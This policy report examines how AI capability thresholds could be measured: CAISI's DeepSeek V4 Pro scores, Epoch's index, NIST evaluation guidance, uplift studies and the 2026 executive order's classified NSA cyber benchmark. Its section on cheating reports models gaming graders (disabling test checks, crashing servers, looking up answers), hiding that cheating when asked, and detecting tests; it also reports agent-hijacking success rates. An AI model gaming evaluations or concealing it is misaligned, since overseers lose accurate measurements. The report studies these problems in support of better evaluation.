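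CAISI doesn't publish the rate at which the best American score rises, but its results allow a rough estimate. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of models. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as the comparison with V4 Pro suggests, the best American score rose by about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's confidence interval of 28 points either way corresponds to only about two weeks of progress in each direction.

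But progress wasn't that steady. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026 with a score of 999. If it was close to the frontier then, American models had gained about 33 points a month since GPT-5, and they gained about 100 a month over the next eleven weeks. An error of 100 points in V4 Pro's score could therefore equal one month of progress or three, depending on which rate applies.

The other way to get a date is to find the American model with the closest score. This can be fragile too. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.1, released three months later, scores 149.7. A Chinese model that matched them in April 2026 would be eight months behind if the evaluator chose GPT-5, but five if the evaluator chose GPT-5.1. A trend line avoids that choice but assumes that progress is roughly linear. CAISI used both methods for V4 Pro and got about eight months each time.

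Both methods also depend on when companies release their models. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro covers only publicly released models, so a stronger but unreleased American model would not have lengthened the lag.

### The dispute over eight months

The Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as conceding that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark table, not DeepSeek's own claim. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and matching Opus 4.6 would have meant a score of 999, so the two sets of tests differ by about 200 points.

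The most detailed criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. They attributed the large difference in scores to three benchmarks: CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI's table supports them. With equal weight for each domain, V4 Pro averages 63 percent and GPT-5.5 averages 83 percent. The three benchmarks account for almost 18 of those 20 points, and for all of Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six benchmarks, and their weighted results on those six are about level, so on two-thirds of CAISI's suite V4 Pro looked like a match for a model less than three months older.

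CAISI's main defense is that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not pick benchmarks after seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to report. Pre-commitment is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, though CAISI gave no date for it, and a public list posted in advance would let outsiders confirm it. It doesn't show that the suite was a fair sample of what AI models do. Counting one abstract reasoning test as much as three mathematics sets was still a judgment call.

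CAISI also pointed out that its suite includes non-public benchmarks, so V4 Pro may have done better on public tests partly because the questions were familiar. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro's widest gap to GPT-5.5, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive, which CAISI described as public in its July report on GLM-5.2. V4 Pro may have been weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks than at answering hard questions. Outsiders can investigate that on CTF-Archive, but they can't check whether PortBench's tasks are sound.

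Brand and Lambert raised three further objections, which differ in strength.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive and used IRT to estimate a full score of 32 percent. For each task CAISI didn't run, IRT predicts the chance of success from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI did not state how many tasks it ran, and the July report still used the estimate. This makes the 32 percent less certain, but it probably didn't distort the combined score much, since IRT can calculate that score from the completed tasks alone, without using the 32 percent as an input.

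CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, by averaging over tasks. It disclosed this and applied the same rule to every model, so the difference is a weak reason to doubt the ranking. However, it could mislead someone comparing CAISI's 46 percent with a leaderboard score.

The third objection is that CAISI's set-up may not have elicited each model's best performance. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argued that a proper comparison should use each model's preferred tools and prompts. CAISI had said that it controlled these settings to keep results comparable, and it had reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up. GPQA Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so that check doesn't show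 that V4 Pro was at its best as an agent. On SWE-Bench Verified, an agent test, CAISI measured 74 percent while DeepSeek reported 80.6, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a web page that reproduces the company's table. CAISI said its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' because of its prompt, software and token budget.

Better tools might raise the American scores as well, so they wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. Brand, the critic who wrote most of the passage, thinks open models are closer to closed ones than the other critic, Lambert, does.

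The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted CAISI's chart, which appeared to show a widening gap, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showing a fairly constant gap. The article did not identify a mistake in CAISI's calculation. CAISI wrote only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months and did not mention a widening gap in its text.

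| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | V4 Pro on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | V4 in general | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on a simulated network attack | Worse than a model 7 months older |
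| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

Eight months is near the long end of these estimates, though well inside the range that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023. It fairly summarizes how V4 Pro did on CAISI's suite, but as an estimate of the general gap between Chinese and American AI, it relies heavily on three tests.

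### A suite that changed within three months

CAISI soon departed from its advance commitment. For its July report on GLM-5.2, it added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, which removed abstract reasoning as a domain and raised the number of current cyber benchmarks from one to two. CAISI does not explain the change in the report.

There may have been good reasons, since ExploitBench tests a skill that matters for national security and ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems in the GPT-5.4 mini run. But V4 Pro got one of its worst results on ARC-AGI-2. Leaving that benchmark out of the table above and weighting the four remaining domains equally narrows V4 Pro's gap with GPT-5.5 from 20 percentage points to 17, and its gap with Opus 4.6 from almost 8 to just over 5.

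CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July. Some of the two-month difference could come from the new suite rather than from Chinese developers catching up. To separate the two effects, CAISI would have to score both models on both suites.

### One ability for every subject

The formula uses a single number for each model's ability in hacking, mathematics and everything else. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, so under this assumption it should do better on every benchmark. But V4 Pro is ahead on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance, but the pattern suggests that the two models have different strengths.

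Treating capability as a single dimension is still a reasonable approximation, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (1 would mean identical rankings). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found that one general dimension dominates the scores, and it named a second, remaining pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the single dimension as a standard assumption of IRT that never holds exactly in practice.

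All four models scored at least 90 percent on the mathematics sets, so these tests, which carry a fifth of the weight, do little to separate strong models. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied at 96 percent on PUMaC, which has 55 problems. At that level, a misread instruction or a flawed question can affect a score as much as mathematical ability.

Another concern is that CAISI had only 35 models, while exam boards estimate the difficulty of a question from large numbers of students. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), difficulty estimates from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six common benchmarks and found that the estimation methods able to handle large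 benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

These findings don't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong. Errors in the estimated difficulty of individual tasks partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, and the 1PL version has fewer quantities to estimate than the alternatives. But CAISI hasn't said which estimation method it used. In May it promised a fuller account of its methodology, and the one-page appendix to its July report explained how it fits the trend lines but didn't name the estimation method.

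### How Epoch AI's index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest public counterpart to CAISI's scale. It uses the same logistic curve with one addition, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on this scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. CAISI's formula has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at separating models.

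Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the same order as CAISI's scale, but Opus 4.6 is about halfway from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and about two-thirds of the way on Epoch AI's.

The stated uncertainty differs much more. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 a 90 percent interval of 152.4 to 163.1, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. CAISI's interval for Opus 4.6 ends more than 200 points below GPT-5.5's score. Epoch AI allows for the quirks of individual benchmarks. CAISI doesn't explain its intervals, but their narrowness suggests that they mainly reflect chance variation across individual tasks and leave out uncertainty about whether CAISI chose the right benchmarks.

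Converting ECI points into months also gives inconsistent results. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, which would equal seven months at that rate. Yet Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for the same period. The most likely explanation is that the frontier has recently risen faster than its long-run trend, so gaining the same number of points takes less time.

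Scores on either scale can also change later. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that new data may shift a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. GPT-5.2, for example, scores 152.0 in one of Epoch's published tables and 153.7 in another. A law that specified a score would also have to specify a fixed version of the scale.

### Overall scores and cyber-only scores

An overall score can hide the ability that a law is about. Hacking has a fifth of the weight in CAISI's V4 Pro suite. If a version of V4 Pro hacked as well as GPT-5.5, scoring 71 percent on CTF-Archive, and was otherwise unchanged, its weighted average would rise from 63 to 71 percent. That is almost exactly the average of Opus 4.6, so its combined score would be about 1,000. A legal threshold at 1,100 would cover GPT-5.5 but exempt this equally capable hacking model.

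The opposite error is also possible. A model could pass an overall threshold because it is good at mathematics and science, even if it wouldn't be much use to a hacker.

Real models show the same kind of difference. In its July report, CAISI fitted a separate scale to the cyber benchmarks alone, and GLM-5.2 came out two months closer to the frontier on that scale than on the overall one. UK AISI found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on short hacking tasks. In the simulated network attack, V4 Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and not a frontier model in hacking. So a model's position even on a cyber-only scale depends on which kinds of hacking the testers include.

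*Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Mythos Preview is scored on the cyber index but not on the general one. On an earlier version of the cyber index, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which a regulator watching only the general index would have missed.

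A threshold meant to limit cyberattacks therefore needs a cyber score, and one meant to limit biological weapons would need a biology score, which neither of CAISI's two scales provides. But a narrower scale uses fewer tests, which is why UK AISI and CAISI were less certain of Kimi K3's cyber score.

Item response theory (IRT) places tasks and models on the same scale, so legislators could define a threshold by the tasks a model can complete rather than by an abstract score such as 1,100. For example, a law could cover any model able to complete a specified kind of attack half the time. Testers could replace tasks with new ones of the same difficulty when the old ones leaked or became too easy.

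## Whether the tests measure what models can do

A threshold based on tasks or scores is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In a post on measurement science, NIST conceded that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A model may score too low on a hacking test because the testers gave it too little time, or too high because it looked up the answers. Even an accurate score may be weak evidence of whether anyone could use the model to do harm.

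NIST published four documents in 2026 that deal with different parts of this problem. None of them is binding.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests | Draft of January 30, 2026; comments closed March 31 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical meaning and precision of a score | Published February 19, 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published March 2026 |
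| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft of November 24, 2026; comments open until February 22, 2027 |

### Matching the score to the purpose

AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends that evaluators define their goals and choose benchmarks to match, then run the tests, and then analyze and report the results. NIST accepts that such tests can't serve every purpose, but considers them useful for organizations short of time, expertise or resources, which describes CAISI fairly well.

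The way testers count successes depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent, which is the figure that matters to an attacker who can keep trying. A company that wants an agent to do its bookkeeping needs it to succeed every time, and an agent that gets each task right 90 percent of the time will complete ten in a row without a mistake only 35 percent of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on this kind of reliability. A threshold meant to limit cyberattacks should probably use the chance of at least one success, and the law would have to specify the number of attempts.

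NIST's list of updates, which runs to November 2026, doesn't include a final version of AI 800-2, but other governments' testers already refer to the draft. For example, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) doesn't cover the special difficulties of testing agents and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides.

### These questions or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a percentage score can refer to. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that testers might have asked. Estimates of the two are often nearly equal, but their margins of error can be very different.

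Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model gets five tries at each. It answers 60 of the questions correctly 90 percent of the time and the other 40 correctly 10 percent of the time, so its average score is 58 percent.

If only these 100 questions matter, the uncertainty comes from luck on individual tries. Each try has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and there are 500 tries, so the standard error is

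√(0.09 ÷ 500) = 1.3 percentage points

and the 95 percent margin is about 2.6 points either way.

If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, the testers may also have happened to pick too many easy ones. The variance between questions is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.154, which brings the standard error to

√((0.154 + 0.09 ÷ 5) ÷ 100) = 4.1 percentage points

and the margin to about 8.1 points. With a legal threshold of 55 percent, a regulator could be fairly confident that the model was above the line on this particular test, but not on questions of this kind.

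| Size of the test | Margin for these questions | Margin for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 try each | ±5.9 | ±9.7 |
| 100 questions, 5 tries each | ±2.6 | ±8.1 |
| 100 questions, 100 tries each | ±0.6 | ±7.7 |
| 400 questions, 5 tries each | ±1.3 | ±4.1 |

Extra tries at the same questions soon stop reducing the second margin, and after that only more questions will. A law would normally need the second margin, since real attackers don't limit themselves to the flaws a benchmark tests.

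CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 seems to mix margins of error that allow for the choice of test items with margins that don't. Its 2.9-point margin for GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive is what the simplest formula gives when it allows for the choice of challenges. The margins of about one point on ExploitBench look too narrow to allow for the choice of only 41 flaws, so the two don't seem equivalent.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties together, much as IRT does. They tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report* says that evaluators should disclose those assumptions and that they can check some of them against the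 results.

The method can also separate two kinds of failure that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning problems. The models tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time when the problems were about small tables of data, but their answers to the same question varied more when the problems were about logical arguments. Someone who can recognize a right answer gains more from repeated attempts at the logic problems, so equal scores may not represent equal danger.

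### When a model cheats

A precise score can still be wrong if the model found a shortcut. In November 2025, CAISI published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study of its own test records by two of its staff, Hamin and Edelman. They counted a solution as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had built it, making the result invalid as a measurement. The model didn't have to break an explicit rule.

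Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the transcripts and found two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Attempts that succeeded through cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
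| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Switched off checks in the tests | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

Only the last rate is high enough to change an overall score much. If a model succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts on CVE-Bench, and cheating accounted for 4.8 percent of all attempts, its score without the cheating would be about 45 percent. CAISI's scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4 on CVE-Bench, published that December, were only about one point apart, so a small difference in how often the two models cheated could have reversed their order.

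Counting every cheated success as a failure is the simplest correction, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Closing the loophole and running the task again gives a better measure. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on what an agent may use. A fixed policy on internet access, for instance, would make scores from different laboratories easier to compare.

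Some shortcuts are themselves informative. A model that crashes a server has not shown that it can exploit the intended flaw, but it has still disabled the server. That might matter to a legislator concerned with attacks on hospitals, though generic attacks of this sort take less skill.

Other testers have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* to the study reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that scores fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that could be solved only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

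In July 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in hacking challenges. According to CyberScoop, the institute wrote that "every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat." The models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably report it when asked. These are attempts rather than successes, so they don't contradict CAISI's low 2025 rates, but those rates are a poor guide to what newer models do.

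Private test data removes one source of contamination. In late July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will start with large vision language models, which work with both images and text. It is therefore of little immediate use for a threshold based on hacking or weapons. Private data also can't prevent grader gaming, because a badly written scoring program is just as easy to fool when the test questions are secret.

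### Why a low score proves little

Even with a perfect set-up, ten failures in a row don't rule out a substantial ability. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten about 6 percent of the time (0.75^10).

The test set-up is also rarely perfect. Missing software limited the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on biology tests, a small token budget limited GPT-5.3 Codex's performance on hacking tests, and refusals can lower any model's score.

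CAISI's January 2025 study of agent hijacking is an early example of how much results depend on the testers' effort. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework described in Weights & Biases' *US AISI’s findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, which alone would have suggested that the agent was fairly secure. After the testers developed new attacks for the model being tested, the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. In another comparison, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

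Better tools and more attempts may not show what a model can do if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) notes that researchers have caught some models detecting evaluations, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use. Such a model could do worse on a test of dangerous skills than it would in ordinary use. Extra computing time doesn't solve this, because the model may use it to confirm that it is being tested.

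Testers can make a low score more convincing by increasing the budget until the results level off, removing safeguards, and letting a second team try. They can also make the test look more like ordinary work and check whether the score changes. None of these steps proves that a model lacks an ability, but they make it less likely that the testers missed one.

### Why a high score may not mean danger

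A model can also score well on a test without being able to help someone cause harm. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on October 28, 2026, is a useful case because it comes closer to a dangerous subject than most public tests do. Scale developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

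DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that both chemists with good reasons and people planning harm might ask them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize and refuse. Scale keeps the data private.

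Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the margin of error for questions of this kind would be at most about four points either way, much smaller than in the 2024 hacking tests, which had 14 challenges. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. They usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

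Those results are good evidence about safeguards and fairly good evidence about chemical knowledge. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Marking a model's answers isn't enough to determine that, because a novice might find the same information in a textbook, misunderstand a correct answer, or lack the equipment and practical skill to use it. But a model that gets a third of the questions wrong could still help a user willing to check its answers.

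NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification) helps organizations combine several tests into an assessment of the qualities they care about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, which is open for comment until October 6. An agency could use it to assess a chemistry assistant for its own laboratory, for example. But a custom assessment is hard to turn into a threshold, because a threshold has to treat all developers alike.

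### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures an AI model's effect on people directly, using the same method as a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which may use the model, or a control group, which has only what people would otherwise use, such as an internet search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know which group a participant belongs to judge the results by a measure fixed in advance. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model.

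For biological risks, the task might be a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Suppose each group has 100 novices, and 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it. The uplift is ten percentage points, with a standard error of

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 100) = 6.1 points

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about −2 to +22 points, which includes both no help and a doubling of the success rate. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 570 people in each group. Evaluators can repeat a benchmark overnight for the price of computing time, but a study of this size needs over a thousand volunteers, supervised laboratories and several months.

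Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who carry out such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and "versioned" test infrastructure, which records exactly which set-up a study used. A developer may update its model partway through a study, and without a fixed version the researchers can't tell which model produced the result. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time they publish.

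Despite these difficulties, an uplift study bears more directly on risk than a benchmark does. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* points out that existing methods compare AI systems with each other but often fail to measure their effect on users and society. A model could score 20 points higher than its predecessor on a biology benchmark without helping novices any more, if both models explain the easy steps and neither can teach the hard ones. An uplift study's control group also shows how much people can do without AI, which a model's test score doesn't measure.

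The method also has limits. Volunteers may be less determined than a terrorist group and less skilled than a state laboratory, so results for novices may not hold for either. Researchers can't ethically test the most dangerous steps. The method also suits hacking less well than biology. Kimi K3 once completed a simulated network attack on its own, and when a model does nearly all the work, testing the model alone may be close enough to the real threat.

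NIST's draft SP 2400-801 could help make such studies more consistent, though its advice may change after the comment period. CONSORT, a standard list of what researchers must report about a medical trial, is a precedent. A comparable list for uplift studies would let legislators see who took part, what the control group could use and how the researchers measured success.

### What happens after release

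Even a good uplift study takes place under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues argue in AI 800-4 that pre-release tests are valuable but can't account for the variety of real use, partly because a model may respond differently to the same input. They want evaluators to keep measuring systems after release, through field studies and incident records, and use the results to improve pre-release tests.

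AI 800-4 is a survey of the problem rather than a set of instructions. CAISI reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao and colleagues sorted what they learned into six kinds of monitoring:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its service is consistent
- whether it is transparent to the people using it and of high quality
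- whether it resists attack and misuse
- whether it complies with regulations
- what large-scale effects it has on people

Security monitoring is the most relevant evidence for a threshold based on dangerous capabilities. If criminals repeatedly used models that scored below the threshold, the threshold would be too high or the test would be measuring the wrong skill. This evidence arrives too late to prevent the first incidents, and it depends on someone noticing that an AI model was involved. The developer has no usage records to check when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

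Even when records exist, sharing them is a problem. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents as one obstacle to monitoring. They also found that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents.

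## Classified cyber benchmarks and the limits on publication

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the federal threshold for AI hacking capability. Both the tests and the threshold are secret. A week after the order, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

The order was a change of course for an administration that had set out to remove rules on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives several causes, including evidence that advanced models had bypassed their developers' guardrails and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Mythos was highly proficient at finding software flaws.

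### Section 3 step by step

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a five-step process.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials.
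3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

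The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If trusted partners were due to receive a model on October 1 and the public on November 1, the government's access could begin on September 1. Some accounts, including Axios' *AI+ Government*, instead place the period before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

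In the second step, "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has passed it, or both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to cover decisions on particular models. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to cover both.

Under its last part, section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under this order, a developer can therefore refuse to take part and still release its model. But this limit applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers, such as the export controls it used to restrict Anthropic's models ten days later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggested that this episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

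Companies may also find it harder to refuse the voluntary scheme as more of them join. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a voluntary framework tends to become the standard of care when most of an industry joins it, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

### NIST advises and the NSA decides

NIST has a minor role in this process. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they develop the tests and design the framework. NIST is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult on the determination itself. The order does not mention CAISI, as Axios noted.

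CAISI's staff may still contribute, because the order allows the agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate" and the NSA already belongs to the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs. But the order doesn't require the NSA to use CAISI's tests or explain any difference between its results and CAISI's. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

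The new threshold differs from the one in the 2023 order in almost every respect:

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold measures | Training compute | Hacking ability in tests |
| Who sets it | Commerce Secretary | NSA and partner agencies |
| Whether the public can see it | Yes, 10^26 operations until revised | No |
| Whether developers can check their own models | Yes, before training | Only if the government shares enough information |
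| What happens above it | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access before release |

The 2026 order would probably be the most useful federal precedent for designing a capability threshold if outsiders could see how many tasks the NSA uses, what budget it gives each model, and how it allows for error. These choices can decide whether a model passes the threshold.

Developers too may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, because the government will share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria won't go through notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses. Foreign developers may also object to handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

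### The halt in June 2026

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The story, which Gizmodo summarized, relied on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

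Cairncross works at the White House and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but he may already have helped run the center. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage it.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to both men on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and praised its expertise. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research.

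Budd gave two main reasons. Open findings help other researchers and organizations that build benchmarks, including the private groups that AI companies hire to look for vulnerabilities. CAISI's reports had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones, and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of Chinese models. He had few American examples because CAISI had not published a full report on an American model for 18 months.

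### What CAISI published afterward

CAISI resumed publishing reports on Chinese models within six weeks of the Journal's story. It published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17, three weeks after Budd's letter. It then published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 on July 23 and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17.

The halt would have been hard to detect from publication dates alone. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the earlier gap between the Kimi K2 Thinking results and the V4 Pro report was at least four months, with no known halt.

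It is unclear why publication resumed. The first July report came out two weeks before the order's August 1 deadline. Officials may have lifted the pause early or decided it didn't apply to Chinese models. Budd's letter may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Reports on American models have not resumed in the same way. NIST's list of CAISI's updates, which runs to November 2026, includes no assessment devoted to an American model since the o1 report of December 2024. The list has gaps, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its safety reports, and both July assessments were already public by then.

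Scores for American models still appear as comparisons in reports on other models, including the GLM-5.2 report. An attacker would learn as much from Mythos Preview's hacking scores in that report as from the same scores in a report on Mythos Preview itself, so concern about attackers can't fully explain the lack of reports on American models. Developers' commercial interests and the confidentiality of their agreements with CAISI may matter more.

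### The August framework

On August 3, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarking process classified but does not require the framework to be, and the framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection. A White House official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

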